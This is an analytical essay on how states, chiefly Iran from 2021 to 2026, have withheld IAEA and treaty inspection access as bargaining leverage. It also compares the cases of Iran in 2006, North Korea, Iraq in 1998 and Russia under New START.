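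Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat usually commits someone to an act they would rather not carry out, which explains why Iran was in no hurry to delete the camera recordings. Deletion would have hurt Iran too, because it would have destroyed the best evidence that Iran's declarations were honest. Iran needed those declarations to be believable to get a deal and the sanctions relief that came with it. In the IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022), Grossi warned that a long interruption would require "significantly more stringent safeguards measures" to check Iran's declarations. A larger permanent gap in the recordings would have meant that Iran had to accept more intrusive inspections later.

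A state can make such a threat more believable by removing its own choice. Schelling noted that a negotiator gains strength when a legislature has limited what he can concede. Iran's 2020 law imposed such limits, but Rouhani's government promptly weakened them with its camera arrangement. According to USIP, parliament voted 221 to 6 to review a report that the arrangement violated the law, but the recording continued. An American negotiator could conclude that Iran's legal deadlines were flexible.

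Iran was also flexible about its deadline for deleting the recordings. *Arms and Influence* (Schelling, 1966) distinguishes deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, from compellence, which aims to make them act. Compellence needs a deadline, because without one the other side can keep putting off compliance. Iran set its deadline for May 2021 and let it pass without deleting the recordings. Grossi said at the time that the two sides had agreed in February on erasing the information when the understanding expired, "and this is not going to happen". Ambassador Gharibabadi urged the negotiating countries to "seize the extra opportunity", and a month later called keeping the recordings a "political decision" to help the talks. Iran still had the recordings as leverage, but it had shown that it was reluctant to delete them.

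### When does withdrawal pay?

A simple condition can show when a state gains by shutting inspectors out. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities for Iran. Let p be the chance that withdrawal wins a concession and G the value of that concession. Let q be the chance that withdrawal brings punishment and S the cost of the punishment. Finally, let B be the value of the benefits that the state receives only while inspectors have access. A state that keeps inspectors in enjoys B. One that shuts them out gives up B and can expect pG − qS instead. Withdrawal therefore pays when

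pG > qS + B

If p = 0.3, G = 100, q = 0.5 and S = 40, the expected concession is worth 30 and the expected loss from punishment is 20. If the host state would also lose benefits worth 20, its total expected loss is 40 and withdrawal is not worthwhile. If those benefits have already gone, the expected loss is only 20 and withdrawal is worthwhile. The break-even point is B = 10. Withdrawal becomes worthwhile because the other side has stopped providing benefits the host state was afraid to lose, even though the state is no more reckless and the threatened punishment is the same.

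Iran was close to the second case by 2021. After the United States left the deal, Iran's oil exports fell from about two million barrels a day to around 250,000, according to Iran International, a broadcaster based outside Iran and critical of its government. The European Union had ended its own nuclear sanctions, but European companies feared American penalties, and the payment channel that European governments set up to protect trade had hardly been used by early 2020, according to Wolters Kluwer. In the note that the IAEA circulated in early 2021, Iran's mission claimed that Iran "has not benefitted from the deal so far". Iran's oil exports before the American exit suggest that this was an exaggeration, but by 2021 continued inspection was bringing Iran very little benefit. Exports later recovered to about 1.3 million barrels a day as China bought more, but those sales did not depend on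 Iran's cooperation with inspectors, so they gave Iran no new reason to keep the inspectors in.

Benefits alone don't explain the timing of Iran's withdrawal, because the United States had restored all the lifted sanctions by November 2018, more than two years before Iran restricted inspections. What changed was probably p, the chance of winning a concession. The Trump administration was trying to increase pressure on Iran and had little interest in making concessions to restore the deal. If p is only 0.1 in the example, the expected concession is worth 10, and withdrawal isn't worthwhile even if B is zero. Biden had promised to return to the deal if Iran did, so his election raised p. But it also gave Iranian conservatives a reason to act before Rouhani could claim a success, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the timing alone.

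Biden's willingness matters because p is the amount by which withdrawal raises the chance of a concession. If Washington was going to lift sanctions anyway, withholding access gained Iran nothing and might have spoiled the deal. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, made this argument to RFE/RL when parliament passed the law. He thought provocative steps would destroy the political will in Washington to compromise, while patience offered a decent chance that both sides would return together. Suppose the chance of relief would have been 50% with inspectors in place and 40% without them. Then p is −0.1, and withdrawal leaves Iran worse off even if nobody punishes it.

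Rouhani has since claimed that this is roughly what happened. According to Iran International, he says his government could have removed the sanctions in February or March 2021 if parliament had not passed the law. Rouhani has an interest in blaming his rivals, and the Vienna talks did not open until 7 April, after the date he gives. Still, he and Fitzpatrick identify the weakest point in the case for withdrawal, which is that a government can see whether a concession follows its threat but not what it would have obtained by waiting.

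Iran also kept q low by moving in stages. Schelling called this "salami tactics," in which each step is too small to justify a strong response. Iran kept the binding safeguards agreement in force and let the other cameras record, so in February 2021 the Board had no complete break in cooperation to punish. Rouhani said then that the understanding with the Agency had prevented accusations of non-cooperation, according to Tasnim's *Parliament Act Observed, Cooperation with IAEA Maintained*. In June 2022, the Board was already about to censure Iran when Iran announced the removal of the cameras. Reuters' *Iran Will Keep IAEA Cameras Turned Off Until Nuclear Deal is Restored* (2022) describes the removal as a response to the censure. Once a state expects to be punished anyway, only the prospect of further punishment can restrain it.

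The condition leaves out anything the state gains from withdrawal itself, such as secrecy or approval at home. These gains belong on the left-hand side. If secrecy is worth 15 to the state in the example, withdrawal brings gains of 45 against losses of 40, so the state comes out ahead by withdrawing even while it is still receiving benefits of 20. Such a state is also harder to win back, because the other side has to make up for the lost secrecy as well as the lost leverage.

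### Why the two sides could not simply trade

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) offers a reason why Iran and the United States could fail to trade the recordings for sanctions relief even if both wanted the exchange. Two states may both prefer a bargain to a costly conflict and still not reach it, because one cannot trust the other to keep the bargain later. Iran could release the recordings only once. A later American president could restore the sanctions, as Trump had done, and Iran would no longer have the recordings to bargain with. Fearon pointed out that bargaining is especially hard when the states are bargaining over something that is itself a source of future bargaining power. He was thinking of strategic territory, but the same difficulty applies to recordings.

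Fearon's theory fits imperfectly because it explains wars between states that act as single decision-makers. In 2021 the alternative to a deal was mostly continued sanctions, and the mistrust came largely from domestic politics, namely American elections and the quarrel between Iran's parliament and president. Fearon also argues that states fail to agree when each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, and this explanation may be more useful here. Withdrawing inspection creates private information. Once the cameras were sealed, only Iran knew how many rotors it had, and any number it gave would sound self-serving.

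This is awkward for Iran as well as its opponents. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe studies how states bargain with nuclear latency, the ability to make a weapon without yet having one. Such a state must both threaten to move closer to a bomb if the other side refuses its demands and promise to stop if the other side agrees. Greater capability makes the threat more believable but the promise less so. Volpe therefore expects this kind of pressure to work best at a moderate level of capability.

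Volpe writes about the enrichment program, however, and inspection affects the bargain differently. Inspectors can confirm that a state has stopped, so by restricting them Iran made its threat more alarming but also made it harder to prove that it had kept a promise to stop. The sealed recordings partly solved this problem because Iran could still offer them as proof of its past conduct. After it removed the cameras, the recordings covered a shrinking share of that conduct. Iran was also enriching uranium to 60% during much of this period, so it is hard to say how much of its bargaining power came from the missing inspections rather than the uranium.

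A deal is also harder to reach if the inspected state believes that inspection exposes it to attack. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that monitoring thorough enough to show compliance can also reveal a state's vulnerabilities. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible, even when both would like to limit their weapons. The sabotage at Karaj gave Iran some grounds for this fear, although there was no evidence against the Agency's cameras. Months before that attack, the country's atomic energy organization had said that the list of monitored facilities would stay confidential to protect them, according to IRNA's *Iran's AEO explanation on joint statement with IAEA* (2021). Sealed storage also suited a state with this fear, because it preserved a record without showing anyone where to strike.

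Danger alone cannot explain the timing, since Iran had accepted much the same monitoring from 2016 until it wanted sanctions relief from a new American president. Danger is a better explanation after the bombing of June 2025. JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) reports that Iran refused to cooperate until it received guarantees for the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists and for its right to enrich uranium. Leverage was still a motive. Late that year an analyst quoted in Iran Daily recommended combining conditional dealings with "the preservation of leverage". But Iran was now also demanding safety guarantees, which are much harder to supply than sanctions relief. An American president can suspend many sanctions by signature, but the Agency cannot promise that nobody will use its inspectors' findings to choose targets.

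## What did Iran gain and lose?

Iran withheld inspection to get sanctions lifted. In November 2026, more than four years after the cameras came down, it was still demanding an end to sanctions, and the UN had reimposed its own. Iran did gain time, a period of leniency from the Agency's Board, and, in June 2026, a sixty-day permission to sell oil, but these gains are hard to trace to the missing inspections. The losses were a gap in the Agency's knowledge that no later agreement can fill and possibly a higher risk of the bombing that began in June 2025.

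### The failed talks of 2022

The summer of 2022 was Iran's best chance to trade the cameras for sanctions relief, because the parties still had a nearly complete draft for restoring the JCPOA. American and Iranian envoys met indirectly in Doha at the end of June but made no progress. On 8 August the European Union, which was mediating, put forward what it called a final text. Iran sent comments in mid-August and again on 1 September. Washington described the second reply as not constructive, and the talks stalled. That autumn Iran violently suppressed nationwide protests, and Russia began attacking Ukraine with Iranian drones. The Biden administration then said reviving the deal was no longer its focus.

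The parties' public statements suggest that they disagreed over two Iranian demands rather than over the cameras. Iran wanted the Agency to close its investigation of the undeclared sites, and it wanted assurance that a later American president would not leave the deal again. It is hard to name a term in the August text that Iran won by removing the cameras. The removal may have kept up the pressure on Washington through August, but Washington had been negotiating since April 2021, when the cameras were still running.

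The Board also kept up its pressure on Iran. On 17 November 2022, it censured Iran again by 26 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Iran responded by starting to enrich uranium to 60% at Fordow.

### What the March 2023 statement restored

A few months later Iran offered to restore some access. In January 2023 inspectors had found particles at Fordow enriched to 83.7%, not far below weapon grade, and Iran faced another possible censure. Grossi went to Tehran, and on 4 March he and Eslami issued a joint statement. Iran would "on a voluntary basis" allow "further appropriate verification and monitoring activities", and a technical meeting would settle the details. Grossi said on his return that the cameras and monitors would go back into operation. Iran's atomic energy organization promptly denied that it had agreed to any new cameras.

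The Board passed no resolution on Iran when it met that week, and its next one came in June 2024. This is the clearest benefit Iran got, and it came from promising to reverse part of the withdrawal. It could still count as a gain from leverage, since a state can only offer to restore access that it has first taken away.

The Biden administration had other reasons to avoid a confrontation in 2023, which weakens this reading. It was negotiating a prisoner exchange, and that September Iran released five Americans in return for the transfer of about $6 billion of Iranian money from South Korea to Qatar. The exchange did not depend on inspections. After Hamas attacked Israel in October, the United States and Qatar agreed to withhold the money.

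Iran restored little monitoring. In May 2023 it let the IAEA install cameras at workshops in Isfahan that made centrifuge parts, and devices to monitor enrichment levels at Fordow and the pilot plant in Natanz. That September it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group by Grossi's count. Inspectors never regained their earlier knowledge of centrifuge production. In September 2025 the IAEA reported that it had last verified Iran's JCPOA commitments on centrifuge manufacturing in February 2021.

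Iran also gained time, which it used to enrich uranium. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew about tenfold between May 2022 and June 2025, from roughly 43 kg to 440.9 kg. By then it had 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges, and a total enriched stock of 9,874.9 kg, about 49 times what the JCPOA allowed. But Iran did this in declared plants that inspectors were visiting, and the Agency published the totals every quarter. Cameras in the rotor workshops would not have prevented any of it. Iran could have built up a hidden reserve of centrifuges in the unwatched workshops, though nobody outside Iran knows whether it did. If it did, that reserve is probably the most valuable thing it gained from the withdrawal.

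### Knowledge that the Agency cannot restore

In its September 2025 report, the IAEA said that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and current stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water, and uranium ore concentrate, and that "it will not be possible to restore" it. The Agency traced this loss to February 2021, when Iran ended the JCPOA monitoring, and said that the removal of the equipment in June 2022 had made it worse.

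Ore concentrate matters as well as centrifuge parts, because it is the raw material for all later uranium processing. If inspectors do not know how much the mills produced, they cannot rule out that some went to an unknown conversion plant. Unrecorded heavy water could similarly supply an undeclared reactor.

The strikes of June 2025 made it even harder to account for Iran's centrifuges. The Agency's satellite analysis showed hits on a building at the Tehran Research Center, where Iran made and tested advanced rotors, and on a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan. Two buildings at Karaj were destroyed. Suppose a workshop made parts unobserved for three years, and Iran now declares that it produced 2,000 rotors and that bombs destroyed 1,500 of them. Inspectors could check neither number. The sealed recordings from 2021 and 2022 might have helped verify production in those years, but the Agency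 had left them where it removed the cameras, including at the Tehran Research Center and two workshops in Isfahan. If the recordings were still there in June 2025, the strikes may have destroyed evidence that could have supported Iran's declarations.

In the summer of 2025 the Agency also lost track of the uranium. It wrote that this gap "urgently needs to be addressed", but did not call this loss irreparable. Inspectors can weigh the uranium again if Iran presents it. They have a good starting figure because they had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% stock before the strikes and estimated the other 8 kg from operating records.

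Even so, a recount might not settle the matter. The Agency treats 25 kg of U-235 as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb, and about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains that much. If Iran presented 395 kg and said the bombing had scattered or buried the rest, the missing tenth would be enough for a weapon after further enrichment.

### Did the monitoring gap make an attack more likely?

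On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The connection between Iran's withdrawal of access and the Board's finding is weak, though the sequence suggests that the withdrawal led to censure and then to war. According to the IAEA's summary of the resolution, the Board based its finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations. That dispute concerned the binding 1974 agreement. It would have existed even if every JCPOA camera had stayed in place, although visits under the Additional Protocol might have helped to resolve it.

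It is still reasonable to think the gap in monitoring contributed to the attack. Because nobody could count Iran's rotors, Israeli planners could not rule out a hidden plant, and the longer the gap lasted, the larger such a plant might be. That would have made waiting look dangerous. The gap also made a peaceful settlement harder to reach, because American and Iranian negotiators had no reliable count of centrifuges to start from when they met in the spring of 2025. On 12 June, Iran responded to the Board's resolution by declaring its new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The Agency would have had earlier notice of the plant under modified Code 3.1.

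Israel's stated reasons for attacking Iran in June 2025, and the circumstances that favored an attack, would have been the same with the cameras running. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu cited a stock of enriched uranium large enough for nine bombs and alleged work on the weapon itself. The world knew about the stock because inspectors had measured it, and cameras in rotor workshops would not have recorded weapon design work. Israel also had an unusual opportunity, since it had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and had damaged Iran's air defenses the previous October. President Trump's sixty-day deadline for a deal had just run out.

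The choice of targets fits the second view better. Israel and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, which were among Iran's best-observed nuclear sites. According to the IAEA, inspectors had been at Fordow on 10 June and at the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June. Uncertainty can even discourage an attack, because a government that suspects hidden centrifuges cannot be confident that bombing the known ones will achieve much.

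The growth of the uranium stock seems to explain more of the decision to attack than the monitoring gap does, but the evidence does not settle causation. Iran expanded enrichment and restricted inspection in the same years and for the same purpose, so a single case is not enough to separate their effects, and the records of the Israeli and American deliberations are not public. In the condition pG > qS + B, an attack counts as a punishment, but only to the extent that withdrawing inspection access made it more likely. If the chance of attack would have been 30% with full monitoring and was 35% without it, the withdrawal added five percentage points.

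### Access after the June 2025 strikes

The inspectors stopped work on 13 June 2025 for their own safety, with Iran's agreement. By the IAEA's account, it had decided by the end of the month to bring them all home, though an anonymous analyst in Tehran, writing for the Stimson Center, a US research institute, says Iran expelled them on 4 July. An Iranian law of 2 July kept them from coming back. Under it, cooperation would resume only when the Supreme National Security Council found that certain conditions were met. These included the guarantees on safety and enrichment that Iran was demanding and, according to the analyst, an end to resolutions that Iran considers political.

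Iran then tried to replace its standing obligation to allow inspections with access it could grant piece by piece. On 14 August it sent the Agency a draft of what it called "a new Arrangement". Inspectors would have to request each visit to an undamaged plant "on a case by case basis". For the damaged plants, Iran would send a report within a month after the two sides finalized the arrangement, and they would negotiate access only after that. The IAEA reports that Grossi held to the safeguards agreement in his reply the next day but offered to discuss inspection methods that took account of Iran's security concerns.

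In Cairo on 9 September, Grossi and Foreign Minister Araghchi signed a compromise on procedures for inspections and notifications at all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. Iran agreed to report on the condition of those sites and their uranium. The agreement partly worked for some weeks. Liechtenstein (2025), in *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, lists the Bushehr power plant, the Tehran Research Reactor and three other facilities in Tehran among the undamaged sites inspectors reached, and in mid-November a team set out for the Isfahan Nuclear Technology Center. News reports from 2026 that name Bushehr as the only site inspected since the bombing omit the other visits.

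Iran did not open the damaged sites or send the report. In late September the UN sanctions returned through snapback, and Iran halted the Cairo agreement. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution, pressing Iran for information about the stockpile. Iran told Grossi the same day that the agreement was terminated.

In a letter of 2 February 2026, which the IAEA quotes, Iran called implementing safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while the threats continued. Grossi attended indirect American-Iranian talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification. Two days after the second session, the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped all verification in Iran. The new war damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and severely damaged the heavy water plant at Khondab.

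### The memorandum of June 2026

On 17 June 2026, Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum to end the war. According to the transcript in Axios' *READ* (2026), Iran would open the Strait of Hormuz, the United States would lift its blockade, and the two sides would negotiate about the nuclear program for sixty days. During that time, Washington would waive sanctions on Iranian oil. Under a final deal, the United States would end all its sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. The memorandum also committed Washington to ending the Board's resolutions on Iran as part of that deal. The analyst Andrea Stricker told Fortune (2026) that Iran had "basically put its wish list" into the document.

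The oil waiver is the closest Iran has come to the relief it demanded in 2021, and Iran obtained it without letting inspectors into any bombed site. But the waiver was part of a package that also reopened one of the world's most important oil routes and stopped a war, which are much more obvious reasons for an American president to grant it. At most, the uninspected uranium gave Iran one more thing to bargain with. In the text that Semafor published, the parties agreed that Iran's enriched stockpile would, at a minimum, be diluted to a lower enrichment level on site, under IAEA supervision.

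Within a week they were arguing about what that meant. Grossi reasoned that the Agency could not supervise the dilution without inspections, and said of them, "This is going to happen." Kazem Gharibabadi, by then a deputy foreign minister, replied that Iran would decide on inspections only as part of a final agreement and after practical steps to end all sanctions (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026, *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating*). As Iran's ambassador in 2021, he had set much the same condition for the camera recordings.

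The sixty days passed without a final deal. In early September American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. New UN penalties are unlikely because Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto them. This referral has therefore harmed Iran less than the one in 2006, which led to a series of sanctions resolutions, but Iran is protected by Russia and China's veto power, not by its treatment of the inspectors.

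### What satellites can and cannot show at Isfahan

Since the strikes, the Agency has followed the damaged sites mainly through commercial satellite images, which can show activity around the tunnels at Isfahan but not inside them. Iran stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in those tunnels before the war. In February 2026 the Agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance and asked for an inspection. According to the IAEA, Iran replied that the complex had been illegally attacked and did not arrange a visit.

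A satellite can photograph a truck at a tunnel entrance, but not what the truck is carrying. The traffic might have been repair crews, guards or the removal of the uranium, and the quantity of uranium is too small for images to show which. The entire 60% stock, in the chemical form in which Iran kept it, would fill only about 130 liters. Operators have to divide it among small, separated containers to prevent a chain reaction, but a few ordinary vehicles could still carry it.

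*Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relayed a CNN report in June 2026 that Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining access points to seal in its enriched uranium. American intelligence sources thought this would complicate any transfer and could help Iran claim that it couldn't reach the material. The sealed tunnels are some evidence that the uranium is still inside, since an empty tunnel needs no protection, but a government might also seal empty tunnels to make others believe they held uranium. Grossi said in July that the Agency believed the stockpiles were still at Iran's nuclear facilities, according to Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026). His judgment is informed and may well be right, but the Agency's formal position is that it cannot give the current size, composition or whereabouts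 of the stock.

The same tunnels may contain the enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Diplomats have said they believe it is there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), though a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location and condition remained unknown. Images of the surface cannot show whether the plant is there or whether anyone has installed centrifuges. Yamaguchi and Gambrell report that both Iran and the Agency say Iran has not enriched uranium since the 2025 war, but the Agency cannot verify this.

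Satellites are much better at recording construction. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more building in 2026 than in any earlier year at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground nuclear site near Natanz. Other governments can use such images to estimate how much Iran is digging and how fast, but someone has to go inside to learn what the halls are for.

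### Self-protection or leverage?

Since the strikes, Iran has argued that it cannot be expected to show inspectors its sites while other countries are bombing them. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman blamed the alleged non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said in November that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect.

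This is a serious argument. Iran was admitting inspectors to Natanz and Fordow within days of the attacks on them. The Agency's General Conference had resolved decades earlier that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, and Grossi recalled those resolutions on the day the bombing started. The safeguards agreement also puts Iran in a difficult position. When Araghchi wrote on 13 June 2025 that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, Grossi reminded him that Iran must declare any transfer to a new location. A truthful declaration would tell the Agency where the surviving uranium was. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi for reports on the stockpile that included its "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels". Those reports go to governments that have bombed Iran, and journalists often obtain the confidential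 ones on the day they circulate.

Iran has not shown that inspectors supplied targets to anyone. The large enrichment sites were public knowledge long before 2025. The closest thing to a documented lapse was minor. After an inspection at Fordow in May 2025, two inspectors took some pages of design information to Vienna that should have stayed at the plant. The Agency returned the pages on 26 May and maintained that they did not compromise security. Iran later withdrew its acceptance of both inspectors.

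The danger explains only part of the pattern of access. Inspectors reached several undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025, only months after the bombing, and Iran ended the arrangement after UN sanctions returned and the Board passed a critical resolution. Iran timed the termination to the Board's vote, much as it had timed the removal of the cameras in June 2022. It might answer that the sanctions were a sign of further hostility, and it was attacked three months later.

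The inspections at Bushehr also weaken the claim that attacks make inspection impossible. Iran reported attacks on the site on four dates between 4 March and 27 April 2026, and satellite images showed damage about 350 meters from the reactor. Inspectors still worked there on 1–3 June and again in September. The plant runs on Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5%, so an inspection there would tell an attacker very little, whereas one at Isfahan could confirm the location of material for ten bombs. The risk of informing an attacker can therefore explain why Iran treats the two sites differently, but not why it has also withheld paperwork. On 18 February the Agency offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at the atomic energy organization's headquarters in Tehran, so that inspectors would not have to visit the bombed site. The war began ten days later, and by June Iran had still not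 confirmed the plant's current status.

Iranian officials have continued to set conditions for verification. Pezeshkian said on 24 September 2026 that "we are willing to submit ourselves to verification", but only as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Stimson Center analyst had described the suspension from the start as both a defense and an offensive strategy. The analyst also noted that writing the suspension into law made any later concession harder to deliver, a drawback that Iran's leaders may have underrated.

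The withdrawal of 2021 and 2022 and the refusal since June 2025 are therefore different acts, even though sanctions played a part in both. Iran ended the JCPOA monitoring at a time it chose, left the binding agreement mostly in operation, and could have reversed the decision in exchange for sanctions relief. The later refusal followed an attack and covers uranium and plants that Iran is legally bound to open to inspectors. Iran would still have a security motive for it if every sanction were lifted. Iran's bargaining strategy does not explain all the access lost since 2025, but the security argument is not convincing for every refusal either.

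By November 2026, Iran and the Agency disagreed even about whether to talk. According to the Associated Press, Iran wrote to the Agency that discussions on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities, and objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that Grossi proposed "incremental steps" that might lead back to normal inspection. According to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" when the Board met on 19 November, and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

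## Have other states withdrawn inspection for leverage?

Iran had ended voluntary inspections once before, in 2006. North Korea, Iraq and Russia have also shut out inspectors they had earlier let in. Each government cited a legal reason, and outsiders argued about whether it was bargaining, protesting or preparing to break a limit. A state's later actions are usually better evidence of its motive than its announcements. A state that is bargaining names a concession the other side could make. A state that is protesting is responding to an affront and may not want a concession. A state that plans to break a limit tends to start the forbidden work soon after the inspectors leave. A state can also have more than one motive, as North Korea did.

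### Iran's first withdrawal, in 2006

In 2003 Iran promised France, Germany and the United Kingdom that it would suspend enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol before ratifying it. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006), Iran removed the Agency's seals at Natanz and two other sites on 10 and 11 January 2006, with inspectors present, to resume centrifuge research. On 4 February the Agency's Board decided to report the case to the Security Council. The next day President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad ordered an end to voluntary cooperation in a letter excerpted in Iran Watch's *Ahmadinejad* (2006). On 6 February Iran told the Agency to schedule inspections only under the 1974 safeguards agreement and to remove any extra surveillance by mid-February.

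In November 2005 Iran's parliament had already passed a law requiring the government to stop its voluntary measures if the case went to the Council. The law was a deterrent threat in Schelling's sense, but it failed, as 27 of the Board's 35 members still voted for the resolution.

After carrying out the threat, Iran offered on 27 April 2006 to settle the Agency's remaining questions, with a timetable to follow within three weeks, provided that its case stayed entirely with the Agency. The IAEA's April 2006 report to the Board quotes the offer. The Security Council kept the case, demanded in July that Iran suspend enrichment, and imposed sanctions in December.

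Iran was also enriching uranium by then. It fed gas into a single centrifuge on 11 February, and two months later it declared that it had reached 3.6% U-235. But it didn't need to shut inspectors out to do this, since it had announced the research a month before it dropped the Protocol and did the enrichment under the Agency's cameras. The Agency could not effectively monitor centrifuge research outside the Natanz pilot plant. In 2021 Iran again let inspectors monitor the uranium while cutting off their view of centrifuge work.

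Iran did not apply the Protocol again until the JCPOA. By then it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, which probably gave the other governments more reason to negotiate than the loss of visits under the Protocol did.

### North Korea's three withdrawals

Under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Agency inspectors stayed on site to monitor the freeze. In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment program. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the United States and its partners then moved to halt the oil.

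On 12 December 2002 North Korea asked the Agency to remove its seals and cameras. The letters that followed appear in the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002). Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General, answered that the safeguards agreement required some of the equipment whether or not the freeze continued. North Korea replied that the freeze was based on its deal with Washington and did not concern the Agency. In 2021 Iran similarly argued that its extra measures were part of a deal the other side had broken.

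North Korea's argument did not cover everything it did, however. Between 21 and 24 December it cut seals and disabled cameras that protected material covered by the binding agreement, including more than 8,000 spent fuel rods in a pond, from which it could extract plutonium. On 27 December it told the inspectors to leave. According to the IAEA, they took the tapes and video cards from 15 cameras. Unlike Iran, North Korea therefore kept no sealed recordings that it could offer to release later.

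In January 2003 North Korea announced its exit from the NPT. It restarted its reactor the next month, extracted plutonium from the rods, and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. North Korea was partly bargaining, since it had proposed a non-aggression treaty with the United States in October 2002. But it moved so quickly to get the plutonium that its actions are better described as preparation to break the limit.

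Inspectors returned in July 2007, after North Korea agreed to shut down Yongbyon in return for more fuel oil. The clearest success for this kind of leverage in any of the four countries came the next year. The United States had said it would take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, then delayed because the two sides had not agreed on how to verify North Korea's nuclear declaration. In September 2008 North Korea had the Agency remove its seals and cameras from the plant that extracts plutonium, and on 9 October it barred inspectors from the whole site. Two days later the United States took North Korea off the list, and inspectors were back at work within days.

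North Korea had asked for one specific act, delisting, which an American president had already promised and could carry out with a signature. Even this success is imperfect evidence, since Washington might have delisted North Korea anyway once the verification talks made progress. The agreement also did not last, and North Korea soon disputed what it had accepted on verification, particularly whether inspectors could take samples.

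In April 2009 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch. North Korea expelled the inspectors within days and tested its second nuclear device on 25 May. The expulsion looks like a protest, because it followed the condemnation and North Korea asked for nothing in exchange for letting the inspectors back. But the test came less than six weeks later, so preparations for it must have begun before the expulsion, and the condemnation may not have been the only reason for expelling the inspectors. They had not returned by 2025.

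### Iraq in 1998

The Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq after it lost the 1991 Gulf War. The Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear programs and its longer-range missiles, and kept an oil embargo in place until inspectors confirmed that it had. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) did most of the inspecting, and the IAEA handled the nuclear part.

On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped UNSCOM from inspecting new sites but let it keep monitoring those it already knew. On 31 October it ended all cooperation with UNSCOM. Iraq wanted the Council to lift the embargo and replace the commission's chairman, Richard Butler. It also accused the inspectors of spying. American newspapers gave this some support in January 1999, when they reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

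The Council condemned the decision and made no concessions. Iraq backed down in mid-November, when American bombers were already on their way, and inspections resumed. Butler reported a month later that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left on 16 December, hours before the United States and the United Kingdom began four days of bombing, and Iraq refused to let them back in. They did not return until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade, and they left again in March 2003, just before the invasion.

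Iraq stated its demand openly and withdrew access in stages, which fits bargaining well. In 1998, the obvious alternative explanation was that Iraq was hiding weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Saddam Hussein told his interrogators that he had worried more about Iran learning how weak Iraq was than about the American response. His refusals still persuaded many governments that he had the weapons.

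### Russia and New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), in force from 2011, worked differently because the United States and Russia inspected each other. Each could deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads and carry out up to eighteen on-site inspections a year. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), in the American Journal of International Law. Inspections mattered most for checking the warhead limit, because satellite images show how many missile silos a country has, but someone has to look under a missile's nose cone to see how many warheads it carries.

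The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States said it was ready to resume in June 2022 and gave notice of an inspection that August. Russia responded on 8 August by exempting all its inspectable sites. It cited a clause in the treaty's protocol that allows temporary exemptions in "exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty", as quoted in DFNC's *Temporary Measures*.

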